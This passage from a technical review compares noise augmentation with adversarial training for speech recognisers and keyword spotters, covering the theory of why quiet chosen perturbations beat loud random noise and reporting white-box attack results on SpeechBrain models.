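| Clean audio, spectrogram | 2.7% | 13.2% | 15.0% | 12.5% | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| Noisy audio, spectrogram | 2.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 6.1% | 0.5% | 5.4% |
| Noisy audio, HuBERT features | 1.5% | 5.3% | 6.3% | 6.8% | 0.02% | 2.0% |

Noise training cut the error by 63% in similar noise and by 51% in MUSAN noise, but nearly doubled it for Common Voice speakers. Adding noise varies the background but not the voices, which explains why it didn't help with unfamiliar speakers, though not why it made the results worse. The problem went away when the models used features from HuBERT, a large network pretrained on unlabelled speech. However, HuBERT needs far more computation than a small keyword spotter, so it is hard to run on a cheap device.

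The loudness of the training noise matters too. In the Aalborg University master's thesis *Robust Keyword Spotting Using Self-Supervised Deep Learning*, Kiss (2023) trained a Transformer keyword spotter on 16,969 labelled clips. Kiss trained a separate model at each of six SNRs, using steady noise shaped like the spectrum of speech. Training at 5 dB raised accuracy at every test level from −10 to 20 dB, including from 42% to 70% at 5 dB. Training at −10 dB raised accuracy at 0 dB from 23% to 54%, but cut it at 20 dB from 75% to 43%. A device meant for a quiet home can therefore become less accurate if its training audio is much noisier than the home.

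Pretraining can provide some of the same robustness as training on noisy speech. In Data2Vec, a network receives unlabeled audio with stretches blanked out and learns to predict the internal values that a second copy of the network computes from the complete audio. *Noise-Robust Keyword Spotting through Self-supervised Pretraining* (2024) compares a model pretrained and trained only on clean speech with a model trained on noisy speech without pretraining. At signal-to-noise ratios above 5 dB, the pretrained model did better, even with types of noise that the other model had trained on.

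Kiss measured a similar crossover in steady noise. At 20 dB, the largest of three pretrained models reached 88% without any noise in its training, while the best noise-trained model of the same size reached 83%. At 5 dB, noise training did better, with 75% against 64%. Combining pretraining with noise training gave 86% at 5 dB and 92% at 20 dB. Pretraining had an advantage because it used an additional 67,874 unlabeled clips, but the results suggest that noise augmentation helps most in loud noise, and that its benefit in mild noise depends on how the model was pretrained.

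### Adding adversarial examples to noisy training data

Sun and colleagues tested whether FGSM examples could improve a recogniser already trained on noisy speech. Their convolutional network, typical of 2018, labels each short frame of audio with a speech sound, and a language model helps turn the labels into words. They trained the network on Aurora-4's mixture of clean and noisy sentences, recorded with two microphones. After each ordinary update, they updated the network again on the same mini-batch with FGSM perturbations added to the features.

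Aurora-4 has four test sets, with and without noise and with and without a change of microphone. The word error rates were:

| Training | Clean | Noise | Other microphone | Noise and other microphone | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy data (baseline) | 3.21% | 6.08% | 6.41% | 18.11% | 11.05% |
| Baseline with FGSM examples | 3.51% | 5.84% | 5.79% | 14.75% | 9.49% |
| Teacher–student | 2.86% | 5.49% | 5.25% | 15.80% | 9.70% |
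| Teacher–student with random signs | 3.62% | 5.69% | 5.60% | 14.89% | 9.48% |
| Teacher–student with FGSM examples | 3.08% | 5.42% | 4.89% | 13.09% | 8.50% |

FGSM examples cut the average WER by 14%, from 11.05% to 9.49%. Each noisy test set has 1,980 sentences and each of the others has 330, so the noisy sets count six times as much in the average. About 92% of the improvement came from the hardest set, which combines noise with a different microphone. In noise without a change of microphone, WER fell only from 6.08% to 5.84%.

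The last three rows use teacher–student training. A teacher network learns from the clean recordings. A student of the same design gets the noisy versions and learns to match both the correct labels and the probabilities the teacher assigns to the clean versions. This requires a clean and a noisy copy of every sentence, which Aurora-4 provides. Teacher–student training lowered the average to 9.70% by itself and to 8.50% with FGSM examples.

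To test whether FGSM examples help only by adding variety to the training data, Sun and colleagues replaced the sign of the gradient with a random +1 or −1. Every feature still moved by exactly 0.3, and the amount of training data stayed the same. Random signs lowered the average WER from 9.70% to 9.48%, less than a fifth of the gain from gradient signs, and raised the error on three of the four test sets. Most of the benefit of the FGSM examples therefore came from the direction of the perturbation.

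This control does not show whether adversarial examples are better than more recorded noise. Independent random changes to a table of features lack the patterns over time and frequency that real noise has, such as the noise in a café or a car. Sun and colleagues had also tuned the size of 0.3 for FGSM, and another size might have suited random signs better. They did not try using the extra update on fresh mixtures of speech and recorded noise, which would be closer to the choice engineers face. None of the studies in this section tested models against attacks, so these results are not evidence of security.

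The gain was smaller on CHiME-4, which is closer to everyday use because part of it consists of people speaking to a tablet on buses, in cafés, in pedestrian areas and on streets. The training data again included noise from the same kinds of places. Training with FGSM examples at a perturbation of 0.1 reduced WER from 30.55% to 28.82% on the real recordings and from 26.57% to 25.16% on simulated ones, a relative reduction of about 5% to 6%. WER fell in all four places, most on buses (from 43.95% to 41.00%) and least on streets (from 18.68% to 18.23%).

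Adversarial training has produced larger gains in keyword spotting. López-Espejo and colleagues describe an earlier study in which retraining on adversarial examples made with FGSM sharply reduced false alarms and missed keywords. In another study they review, adding an adversarial penalty to the loss worked better for distant speakers and in noise than retraining on adversarial examples did.

The most detailed figures come from *Disentangled Training with Adversarial Examples For Robust Small-footprint Keyword Spotting* (2024). The spotter had about 250,000 weights and listened for four phrases, such as "volume up" and "take a picture". It trained on American speakers with noise at 0 to 20 dB, while the test used other accents and other types of noise. The table gives the share of keywords that the spotter missed when its threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of the other clips:

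| Training | Missed at 20 dB | Missed at 10 dB |
|---|---|---|
| Clean audio | 9.03% | 13.59% |
| Recorded noise | 7.33% | 12.55% |
| Recorded noise and SpecAugment | 6.28% | 11.98% |
| The same with adversarial examples | 6.20% | 10.04% |
| Adversarial examples normalised separately | 5.77% | 8.59% |
| Every kind of training audio normalised separately | 4.98% | 7.15% |

The study's headline result is a 40.31% relative drop in the false-reject rate at 10 dB, from 11.98% to 7.15%. Ordinary adversarial training, with eight steps of PGD, removed only 16% of the false rejects at 10 dB and about 1% at 20 dB.

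The rest of the gain came from a change to batch normalisation, which rescales the values in each layer of a network using the mean and spread of the current mini-batch. Adversarial examples have different statistics from ordinary recordings, so normalising the two together can distort the scaling. The researchers gave the adversarial examples their own normalisation layers during training and removed these layers from the finished keyword spotter. For the last row of the table, they also normalised clean, noisy and SpecAugmented audio separately.

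Separating the ordinary recordings might have helped even without adversarial examples, but the study did not test this or include a random-sign control. The drop from 11.98% to 8.59%, a relative reduction of 28%, is a safer estimate of what adversarial examples can add at 10 dB, because that model kept the ordinary recordings together. When the researchers used several perturbation sizes, each with its own normalisation, the spotter missed 10.48% of the keywords, more than with ordinary adversarial training.

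At 20 dB, recorded noise and SpecAugment together removed 30% of the misses that remained after clean training, more than adding adversarial examples afterwards did. At 10 dB, they removed only 12%, and adversarial examples made the larger difference. The study didn't include a keyword spotter trained on only clean audio and adversarial examples, so it can't show whether adversarial examples could replace recorded noise.

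### Adversarial examples in place of recorded noise

Qi, Chen and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison in *Robust Automatic Speech Recognition via WavAugment Guided Phoneme Adversarial Training* (2023). They used several methods to fine-tune the same pretrained recogniser, SpeechLM, on 100 hours of LibriSpeech audiobooks, then tested each version on CHiME-4 and seven other datasets, which include meetings, talks and financial audio.

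One method was WavAugment, which randomly adds MUSAN noise or echo, shifts the pitch, removes a band of frequencies or silences short stretches. Another was the adversarial training that Sun and colleagues had proposed. The third, WAPAT, is their own and combines the two ideas. The figures are word error rates, and the last column is the mean of the seven results in their table:

| Fine-tuning method | LibriSpeech clean | CHiME-4 | Mean of the other seven |
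|---|---|---|---|
| SpecAugment | 3.32% | 45.49% | 33.5% |
| WavAugment | 3.34% | 35.65% | 33.8% |
| Adversarial examples | 3.36% | 46.10% | 33.4% |
| WAPAT | 3.32% | 32.68% | 32.6% |

On CHiME-4, the test with everyday noise, random augmentation did about ten points better than adversarial examples. On the other datasets, adversarial examples did slightly better. The CHiME-4 result is the most direct evidence here that adversarial examples are a poor substitute for recorded noise.

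This is a single comparison by researchers who were promoting a third method. Qi and colleagues describe their adversarial baseline as perturbing the waveform, whereas Sun and colleagues perturbed the features, so the baseline may not exactly reproduce the earlier method. Sun and colleagues also started from a model trained on noise, while Qi and colleagues started from one trained on audiobooks. The two results are consistent if adversarial examples mainly refine what a model has learned about noise and can't replace training on noise, but neither paper tests this explanation.

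WAPAT perturbs a representation inside the recogniser. A part of SpeechLM that stays fixed during this training turns the audio into units similar to phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language. For each mini-batch, the training program then does the following:

1. It computes this representation for the original recording and for a randomly augmented copy.
2. It finds a one-step perturbation that raises the recogniser's loss. An extra term favours perturbations for which the original and the augmented copy still lead to similar predictions.
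3. It limits the perturbation to 0.01 and updates the recogniser on the perturbed representation.

Qi and colleagues use random augmentation to guide the choice of adversarial perturbation. They report an average WER over the eight datasets of 36.47% without adversarial training, 35.18% with perturbations chosen without this guidance, and 32.58% with the full method. Two thirds of the improvement therefore appeared only with guidance from recorded noise and the other random changes. Raising the perturbation limit to 0.015 increased the average WER to 33.24%.

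These averages are not fully reliable. The WAPAT average matches the eight results in the paper's table, but the eight results for adversarial examples average 35.0%, not the reported 36.24%. The SpecAugment average is too high by a similar amount. The table has no separate results for the model without adversarial training, so nobody can check its average this way. Going from 36.47% to 32.58% is a relative improvement of 10.7%, but the abstract gives 6.28%. WAPAT still has the lowest WER on CHiME-4, and it matches or beats every other method in the table above on the other datasets.

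Kiss's thesis compares "multi-style" training with domain-adversarial training, in which a side branch learns to identify the type of background noise. The thesis calls the second method "adversarial", but it involves no adversarial perturbations, so the thesis does not compare the two methods discussed here.

The noise branch gave small gains at best. At 5 dB, the smallest model's accuracy was 50.8% after clean training and averaged between 50.4% and 51.6% with the branch, depending on how strongly the branch influenced the rest of the network. Using the branch during pretraining lowered accuracy in noise at 0 dB to 40.1%, from 47.5% with ordinary pretraining.

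The thesis doesn't fairly test even this method against noise augmentation. Kiss's strong results with noise came from models trained and tested on one type of noise. The domain-adversarial experiments used a mixture of four types, where ordinary noise training did far worse than clean training (20.1% against 50.8% at 5 dB). Baranger and Maison mixed different noises and found clear gains, so the poor result is more likely due to a fault in the training set-up than to a general weakness of mixed noise.

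### The price on clean speech

Training with recorded noise did not always make clean speech harder to recognise. Baranger and Maison's best noise-trained models had a lower error rate on clean clips than their best clean-trained ones (2.1% against 2.7%). Noise training reduced accuracy when the training noise was far louder than the noise in use, or when the speakers were unfamiliar. A test on clean speech from the usual speakers would reveal neither problem.

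The clearest loss from adversarial examples is on Aurora-4, where WER on clean sentences rose from 3.21% to 3.51%, or three more errors per thousand words. In the teacher–student experiments, gradient signs raised clean WER from 2.86% to 3.08%, while random signs raised it to 3.62%. Part of the loss therefore comes from disturbing the features in any direction.

Other studies found no loss of accuracy on clean speech. In Qi and colleagues' table, error on clean LibriSpeech stayed between 3.32% and 3.36% for every method, though a model fine-tuned on LibriSpeech has little room to get worse there. In *Disentangled Training with Adversarial Examples For Robust Small-footprint Keyword Spotting*, accuracy on an older version of Speech Commands, without added noise, rose from 97.32% to 97.64% with ordinary adversarial training and to 97.81% with separate normalisation.

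Adversarial training loses little accuracy on clean speech in these studies, partly because the researchers chose a perturbation size that would keep recognition of ordinary speech accurate. Sun and colleagues picked the size with the lowest error on a development set, and the keyword researchers used 0.2 for their own recordings but 0.1 for Speech Commands because those values worked best. Someone defending against an attacker has to choose the size based on what the attacker can do, and may lose more accuracy on clean speech.

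## Why can a model that copes with loud random noise fail under a quiet chosen perturbation?

Random noise changes thousands of audio samples, but the effects of those changes on the model mostly cancel out, while an attacker can make every change push the model towards the same mistake. In a simple model of one second of audio, a chosen perturbation has the same effect as random noise with about 126 times its amplitude, a difference of 42 dB. A speech model can therefore make very few errors in loud noise and still fail when an attacker changes a clean recording very slightly.

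### Adding up 16,000 small changes

Suppose a keyword spotter chooses between "stop" and "go" with a linear score:

$$s(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i + b$$

The $x_i$ are the audio samples, the $w_i$ are weights and $b$ is a constant. The spotter outputs "stop" when the score is positive. One second of audio at 16 kHz has $n = 16{,}000$ samples. Assume that every weight is either $w$ or $-w$, and that a perturbation moves each sample up or down by $\varepsilon$.

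An attacker who knows the weights moves each sample in the direction that lowers the score. Each one lowers it by $w\varepsilon$, so the total shift is $16{,}000\,w\varepsilon$. If the directions are random, about half of the changes raise the score and half lower it. The average shift is then zero. The variances of independent changes add up, so the typical shift (the standard deviation) is $\sqrt{16{,}000}\,w\varepsilon$, or about $126\,w\varepsilon$. The ratio of the two is

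$$\frac{n\,w\varepsilon}{\sqrt{n}\,w\varepsilon} = \sqrt{n} \approx 126, \qquad 20\log_{10}126 \approx 42\text{ dB}$$

For example, if the weights have size 1, the score is 16 and the speech has a power of 0.01, a chosen change of 0.001 per sample reduces the score to zero at an SNR of 40 dB. Random changes of 0.001 typically shift the score by only 0.126. To change the answer in 1% of attempts, random noise needs an amplitude of about 0.054, an SNR of 5 dB. The gap is 35 dB here because the 1% of draws that cause errors are unusually harmful, at least 2.3 standard deviations from the average.

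The 42 dB figure holds only if the score is linear, the noise samples are independent and the attacker knows the sign of every weight. If the limit applies to each sample separately, the weights must also be equal. With that limit, if only 1,000 samples affected the score, the ratio would be about 32, or 30 dB. If the limit applies to the perturbation's total energy, the attacker can put more of it where the weights are large, and the ratio is $\sqrt{n}$ for any weights.

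The samples in everyday noise are correlated. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extend the theory to such noise. In the linear example, correlation alone need not close the gap. Noise confined to frequencies below 4 kHz still varies in 8,000 independent ways per second, so even if the spotter uses only those frequencies, the gap is 39 dB. Much less of the effect cancels out when the noise is a nearby voice saying "go", because its samples already form a pattern that the spotter associates with that word.

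### Why random trials miss the error

In the example above, random changes of 0.001 reach the boundary only if all 16,000 have the right sign, which has a probability of $2^{-16{,}000}$, or about one in $10^{4816}$. With changes of 0.002, three quarters of them must have the right sign, and the probability is still below one in $10^{900}$. Noise augmentation draws perhaps a few hundred noisy copies of a recording during training, so it will practically never include a quiet perturbation like the attacker's.

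*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) reaches the same conclusion under more general assumptions. Even for an input that is very easy to attack, the number of random trials needed to find one error can grow exponentially with the number of input values. The paper traces this to the margin, the distance between typical inputs and the boundary where the model's answer changes. This margin can be large compared with the shift from random noise but small compared with the shift an attacker can cause. Without a suitable margin, random noise causes errors at a rate that does not approach zero as the number of input values grows.

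Making a model robust to most perturbations can also reduce its accuracy less than making it robust to all of them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows this for linear regression with Gaussian inputs. If the model may fail on a fixed fraction of perturbations, however small, the drop in accuracy disappears as the number of inputs grows, but some drop remains if the model must withstand every perturbation.

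### How far the argument extends to neural networks

For an input with $d$ values, a perturbation in a random direction must be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer to have the same effect. Length here means the square root of the summed squared changes. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, distinguished robustness to random noise from robustness to attack in theory. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, then extended this square-root rule from linear classifiers to curved ones.

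The paper also covers attackers who can combine only $m$ randomly chosen directions, and who need a perturbation of length about $\sqrt{d/m}\,r$. For one second of audio, an attacker limited to 160 directions, 1% of the total, needs a perturbation ten times as large as an unrestricted attacker's. That makes it 20 dB louder, but still 22 dB quieter than random noise with the same effect, so the attacker keeps much of its advantage over random noise even with 99% of the directions blocked.

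Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on four image networks, with 1,000 images for each. On average, the measured lengths were 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted ones, whether the attacker could use all the directions or as few as 1% of them. These measurements did not include purely random noise, for which the theorem gives only wide bounds. A single random direction can run almost parallel to the boundary and meet it very far away, if at all.

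The rule also requires a nearly flat boundary. Fawzi and colleagues measure flatness by the radius $R$ of the largest ball that fits on either side of the boundary at its most curved point. Their condition is

$$\frac{r}{R} \le \frac{0.2}{\zeta}\cdot\frac{m}{d}$$

where $\zeta$ is a constant of at least 1. For purely random noise on a one-second clip, $m/d$ is 1/16,000, so the radius must be at least 80,000 times the distance to the boundary. If the boundary curls around the recording, random noise reaches it sooner and the gap shrinks. In the extreme case of a sphere centred on the recording, every direction is equally dangerous and the attacker has no advantage. If the boundary curves away from the recording, random noise may never reach it.

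In two-dimensional slices, the image networks' boundaries looked almost flat except where several classes met. The researchers did not measure curvature in all dimensions, which is very hard. Speech recognisers' boundaries may be less flat. Carlini and Wagner blame the failure of their one-step targeted attacks on the audio feature calculation and DeepSpeech's many rounds of recurrent processing, both of which are strongly non-linear. One step did cause untargeted errors, so a flat boundary may be a reasonable approximation for small mistakes but not for making the recogniser output a whole chosen sentence.

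### From errors in noise to the nearest error

If the boundary is flat, the error rate in Gaussian noise determines how far away it is. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give the formula

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $\mu$ is the share of noisy copies of one input that the model gets wrong, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the normal quantile. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.33 because a normal variable is less than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 99% of the time. Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and it is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$ regardless of how many samples the clip has.

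For a one-second clip and noise with $\sigma = 0.01$, an SNR of 20 dB if the speech has a power of 0.01, the formula gives:

| Error rate in noise | Distance to nearest error | Change per sample if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.023 | 0.00018 |
| 0.01% | 0.037 | 0.00029 |
| 0.0001% | 0.048 | 0.00038 |

The noise typically has a length of $0.01 \times \sqrt{16{,}000} = 1.26$, which is 54 times the distance in the first row. Cutting the error rate a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, moves the boundary only about 60% further away, so an attacker has to make the perturbation 4 dB louder. An engineer who looked only at accuracy in noise would see a huge improvement, even though the model is only slightly harder to attack.

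Tolerating louder noise moves the decision boundary further from the input than making fewer errors at the same loudness does. Doubling the noise level at which the model has a 1% error rate doubles the distance to the boundary. To get the same distance at the original noise level, the error rate would have to fall from 1% to about one in 600,000.

Guimarães and colleagues trained for keyword spotting with a budget of 0.0015 per sample, which allows a perturbation of length 0.19. For a flat boundary to be that far from the recording, the error rate at $\sigma = 0.01$ would need to be about one in $10^{80}$. An error rate of 3% at $\sigma = 0.1$, where the noise has as much power as the speech, would imply the same distance. But that noise has a length of about 12.6, and a real network's boundary may not stay flat that far out.

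The formula applies to each recording separately. A spotter with 99% accuracy on a noisy test set might fail on 1% of the noisy copies of every clip, or on every noisy copy of 1% of the clips. The test-set average is the same in both cases. Ford and colleagues measured error rates for individual images, using a network trained and tested on Gaussian noise, and found that about 40% of the images had a rate of at least 0.1%.

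They also compared the formula with the nearest errors that PGD could find for several image networks. Most results were close to the prediction for a flat boundary. For one photograph, the formula predicted a particular kind of error at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack found a different kind of error at only 0.024, so the predicted distance to one kind of error can be much larger than the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

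Ford and colleagues also prove a result that holds for a boundary of any shape. If a model gets a share $\mu$ of an input's noisy copies wrong, and $\mu$ is below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ of an error. This follows from the geometry of Gaussian noise, so it applies to audio as much as to images. With 1% errors at $\sigma = 0.01$, at least half of the noisy copies of a one-second clip are within 0.023 of an error. The theorem doesn't give a distance for the clean recording, and the formula for that distance holds only if the boundary is nearly flat.

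### Are the two kinds of robustness independent?

Ford and colleagues conclude that errors in noise and adversarial examples are two signs of the same weakness. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, conclude that the two kinds of robustness are independent. They trained image networks either on ten common changes, including Gaussian noise, blur, rotation and loss of contrast, or on adversarial examples. Their robustness score is accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on clean ones:

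| Training | Gaussian noise | Blur | Contrast | Mean of all ten | White-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| Ten common changes | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| PGD examples | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.42 |

Training on common changes hardly helped under attack, and adversarial training left the mean score for common changes at 0.85. But that mean combines large effects in both directions. PGD training helped about as much with Gaussian noise and blur as training on those changes did, and made the network worse with low contrast. Ford and colleagues found much the same on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training raised accuracy from 59.3% to 82.8% on one type of noise and lowered it from 92.2% to 77.0% on low-contrast images. The measurements agree more closely than the conclusions drawn from them. "Independent" is a poor description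 of a training method that improves performance on noise and reduces it on other changes.

The distance formula can also explain why training on common changes seemed useless under attack. Laugros and colleagues measured accuracy under attacks of set sizes, whereas Ford and colleagues measured the distance to the nearest error. Suppose noise training increases the distance from an input to a spotter's decision boundary from 0.023 to 0.037. An attacker allowed a perturbation of length 0.19 succeeds against both versions, so accuracy under attack is zero before and after. Searching for the smallest successful perturbation would reveal the 60% increase in distance. Laugros and colleagues didn't run such a search, so we don't know whether their network improved in this way.

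In Ford and colleagues' tests on image networks, both training methods increased the tolerated noise level and the distance to the nearest error, but Gaussian noise training had more effect on the noise level and adversarial training had more effect on the distance. The adversarially trained network also departed furthest from the flat-boundary formula. Its errors were further away than its performance in noise implied, so the formula can't predict the full benefit of adversarial training.

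An adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits departed from the formula even more. It resisted small perturbations, but its accuracy in Gaussian noise was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for a normally trained classifier. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a threshold that the network learned to apply to the pixels. A threshold removes small changes completely, but a larger change can cross it and have its full effect.

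Pizzi and colleagues class Fawzi and colleagues (2016) as supporting independence between robustness to random noise and robustness to chosen perturbations, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, as supporting a link. Neither paper fully fits that division. Fawzi and colleagues found a large gap between the two kinds of robustness, but under their rule the two rise together. If the decision boundary is nearly flat and moves twice as far away, the model tolerates twice as much of both random noise and chosen perturbation. Li and colleagues found a link, but for classifiers that also add noise to every input at recognition time. They describe Gaussian noise training alone as an ineffective defence, and their own model was vulnerable when they removed the noise at recognition. *Classification-Denoising Networks* (2024) likewise calls noise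 at test time critical.

*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) supports a link between adversarial robustness and Gaussian noise specifically. The study injects noise into an image network's internal activations, shaped by how those activations respond to altered images. Noise shaped by Gaussian-noised images protected against attacks about as well as noise shaped by adversarial examples, particularly in white-box tests. Noise shaped by other everyday image changes gave less protection, and robustness to one such change mostly did not carry over to others. This is a reason to doubt that training a speech model on echo or speed changes would have the same effect as training it on Gaussian noise.

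### What may be different in speech

Recordings vary in length, while image networks usually receive inputs of a fixed size. A recording's total length is a poor guide to how much easier it is to attack, because a recogniser makes many decisions and each word depends mainly on a short stretch of audio. If a decision depends on half a second, or 8,000 samples, the square-root rule gives a ratio of about 89, or 39 dB. Applying the rule to all 240,000 samples of a 15-second recording gives 490, or 54 dB, which would be right if every sample affected one decision.

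If any wrong word counts as an error, longer sentences also give an untargeted attack more opportunities, because they contain more words. In some sentences, the recogniser already gets a word wrong on the clean recording, so the distance to the nearest error is zero.

A model's error rate in noise gives almost no information about how large a perturbation a targeted attack needs, because random noise may turn "soon undeceived" into nonsense but will practically never produce the attacker's sentence. The attacker also has to change many frames at once, and *WaveGuard* notes that the output for one frame depends on other frames.

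Many recognisers then combine the acoustic network's output with a language model, which favours likely sequences of words. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) contrasts this with the single network of a typical image system. A language model can correct a misheard sound, so that a larger perturbation is needed to cause an error, but it can also replace a slightly garbled word with a different real one. The search for the best sentence also involves abrupt choices between candidates, whereas the theorem for curved boundaries assumes that the boundaries are smooth. Most keyword spotters are closer to image classifiers, since they choose one label from a short list.

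Human hearing complicates the comparison further, because perturbations are measured by their energy, not by how noticeable they are. *Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples* (2020) lists the ear's time-dependent processing among the reasons audio attacks differ from image attacks. A loud sound masks quieter sounds close to it in time and frequency, so an attacker can add a stronger perturbation during a loud vowel than during a pause without a listener noticing. Pizzi and colleagues note that images have no counterpart to this kind of masking.

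Masking limits where the attacker can put the perturbation, but the image results suggest that attacks can often succeed within such limits. Fawzi and colleagues restricted one attack to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at different sizes and positions in a picture. This left less than 1% of the possible directions, but the attack still changed the network's output with a pattern too faint to see.

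## Does noise augmentation make a speech recogniser harder to attack?

Noise augmentation makes some recognisers slightly harder to attack, but it rarely stops an attacker who has the model's weights. In the most detailed test, from 2024, noise augmentation cut the success rate of a white-box attack from 88.3% to 74.0% on one recogniser and by at most 2.3 percentage points on three others. On two of the four, the attacker also had to make the perturbation about 3 dB louder.

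An attack can become harder because it fails more often, needs a louder perturbation or takes more steps to compute. But a louder perturbation helps the defender only if a person or a detector notices it, and extra steps only delay an attacker who has time.

### Twelve recognisers under one attack

Pizzi and colleagues hoped that noise augmentation might provide some resistance to attack without the cost of computing perturbations during training. They tested four recognisers from SpeechBrain, an open-source speech toolkit:

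- **wav2vec** adds a small network to a pretrained wav2vec 2.0 model and outputs single characters.
- **seq2seq 1** combines convolutional and recurrent layers with a Transformer language model. It chooses among 5,000 word fragments.
- **seq2seq 2** has a similar acoustic network but chooses among 1,000 fragments and uses a recurrent language model.
- **Transformer** uses Transformers for both the acoustic network and the language model, with 5,000 fragments.

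They trained each recogniser in three ways on the first 100 hours of clean LibriSpeech: without augmentation, with speed changes only, and with speed changes, background noise and echo. They then ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on 300 recordings for each of the twelve models, allowing up to 3,000 steps per recording. The attacker had full access to each model and computed new perturbations for it. An attack succeeded only if the transcript matched the attacker's phrase exactly.

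Pizzi and colleagues measured loudness mainly by segmental SNR, which splits the recording into $M$ short frames, calculates the SNR of each and averages the results:

$$\text{SNR}_{\text{seg}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} 10\log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{speech},m}}{P_{\text{perturbation},m}}$$

Segmental SNR averages the SNR of individual frames, so a pause counts as much as a vowel. Suppose a recording has one loud frame at 30 dB and one nearly silent frame at −10 dB, with the same perturbation power in both. Its segmental SNR is 10 dB, and its ordinary SNR is about 27 dB. Segmental SNR is closer than ordinary SNR to what people hear, since a perturbation is easier to notice in a pause. A lower value under attack means the attacker needed a louder perturbation.

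These are the 2024 results. The WER column is for speech with ordinary background noise, and the other columns are for the attack:

| Recogniser | Augmentation | WER in noise | Attacks that succeeded | Steps to first success | Segmental SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec | None | 5.39% | 100.0% | 155 | 18.54 dB |
| | Speed | 5.06% | 99.6% | 343 | 14.08 dB |
| | Speed, noise, echo | 5.12% | 100.0% | 158 | 18.28 dB |
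| seq2seq 1 | None | 19.52% | 88.3% | 454 | 9.34 dB |
| | Speed | 20.02% | 86.0% | 323 | 9.47 dB |
| | Speed, noise, echo | 11.51% | 74.0% | 479 | 6.69 dB |
| seq2seq 2 | None | 21.08% | 98.3% | 107 | 19.37 dB |
| | Speed | 20.02% | 99.6% | 113 | 18.84 dB |
| | Speed, noise, echo | 14.35% | 96.0% | 186 | 15.93 dB |
| Transformer | None | 19.91% | 100.0% | 19 | 28.89 dB |
| | Speed | 19.47% | 100.0% | 18 | 27.23 dB |
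| | Speed, noise, echo | 18.85% | 100.0% | 20 | 27.59 dB |

None of the twelve models was trained on adversarial perturbations, so the results show what noise augmentation adds to plain training, but not how it compares with adversarial training. The same is true of the study by Żelasko and colleagues discussed below.

### Fewer successful attacks

Full augmentation clearly reduced successful attacks only on seq2seq 1. They fell from 265 of 300 to 222, far more than chance differences between recordings would explain. On seq2seq 2, they fell from 295 to 288, which could be chance. On wav2vec and the Transformer, every attack succeeded with or without full augmentation.

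An attack that fails in this test can still leave the user with a wrong transcript. In one example from *Comparative Study on Noise-Augmented Training and its Effect on Adversarial Robustness*, a page of audio samples for a 2025 revision of the paper, the speaker says "they of course must all be altered" and the attacker wants "look at that he held out his hand". The fully augmented seq2seq model output "look at that he'll be out of it", which counts as a failed attack even though almost nothing of the spoken sentence is left.

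The same model made only one mistake in the seven words when the recording had background noise at a segmental SNR of −4.8 dB. This noise was more than 20 dB louder than the adversarial perturbation, which was at 15.9 dB. Without augmentation, the recogniser got five of the seven words wrong in the same noise, so augmentation had worked very well against the background noise it was meant for.

The averages suggest that in many failed attacks, the recogniser still transcribed part of the attacker's phrase. On seq2seq 1, the WER against that phrase rose from 5.5% to 14.9% with full augmentation. Successful attacks add no errors to this average, so the 78 failed ones must have averaged a WER of about 57%. Pizzi and colleagues don't report the WER against the words actually spoken in the attacked audio, so we can't judge whether augmentation gave users better transcripts.

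### Louder perturbations

With full augmentation, segmental SNR under attack fell by 2.7 dB on seq2seq 1 and 3.4 dB on seq2seq 2, so the attacker needed about 36% and 49% more perturbation amplitude, respectively. It fell by 1.3 dB on the Transformer and 0.3 dB on wav2vec, or about 16% and 3% more amplitude.

The result for seq2seq 1 is hard to interpret because the average includes failed attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack makes its perturbation quieter only after it has produced the chosen phrase, so the perturbation tends to be loud when an attack fails. If failed attacks averaged 18.5 dB louder than successful ones, the extra failures alone would explain the whole 2.7 dB drop. In the three audio samples of this attack, the failed attacks on the fully augmented model were 3 to 18 dB louder than the successful attacks on the unaugmented model. The extra failures therefore probably account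 for part of the drop.

The seven additional failed attacks on seq2seq 2 can't account for the drop there, because they would have had to be almost 150 dB louder than the rest to do so. The result on seq2seq 2 is therefore the study's best evidence that noise augmentation can force an attacker to use a louder perturbation.

The choice of recogniser affected resistance to this attack much more than augmentation did. Without augmentation, the perturbations that fooled the two seq2seq models differed by 10 dB, even though the models have similar acoustic networks. The Transformer with full augmentation was still fooled by perturbations 18 dB quieter than those that fooled seq2seq 1 without any. Part of the difference between recognisers may reflect how well the attack's settings suited each one, since Pizzi and colleagues used only one white-box attack.

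### More steps for the attacker

The number of steps before the first success rose by 79 on seq2seq 2 (from 107 to 186), but by only 25 on seq2seq 1, three on wav2vec and one on the Transformer. Even the largest increase is small compared with the 3,000 steps the attack allowed, most of which are used to make a successful perturbation quieter.

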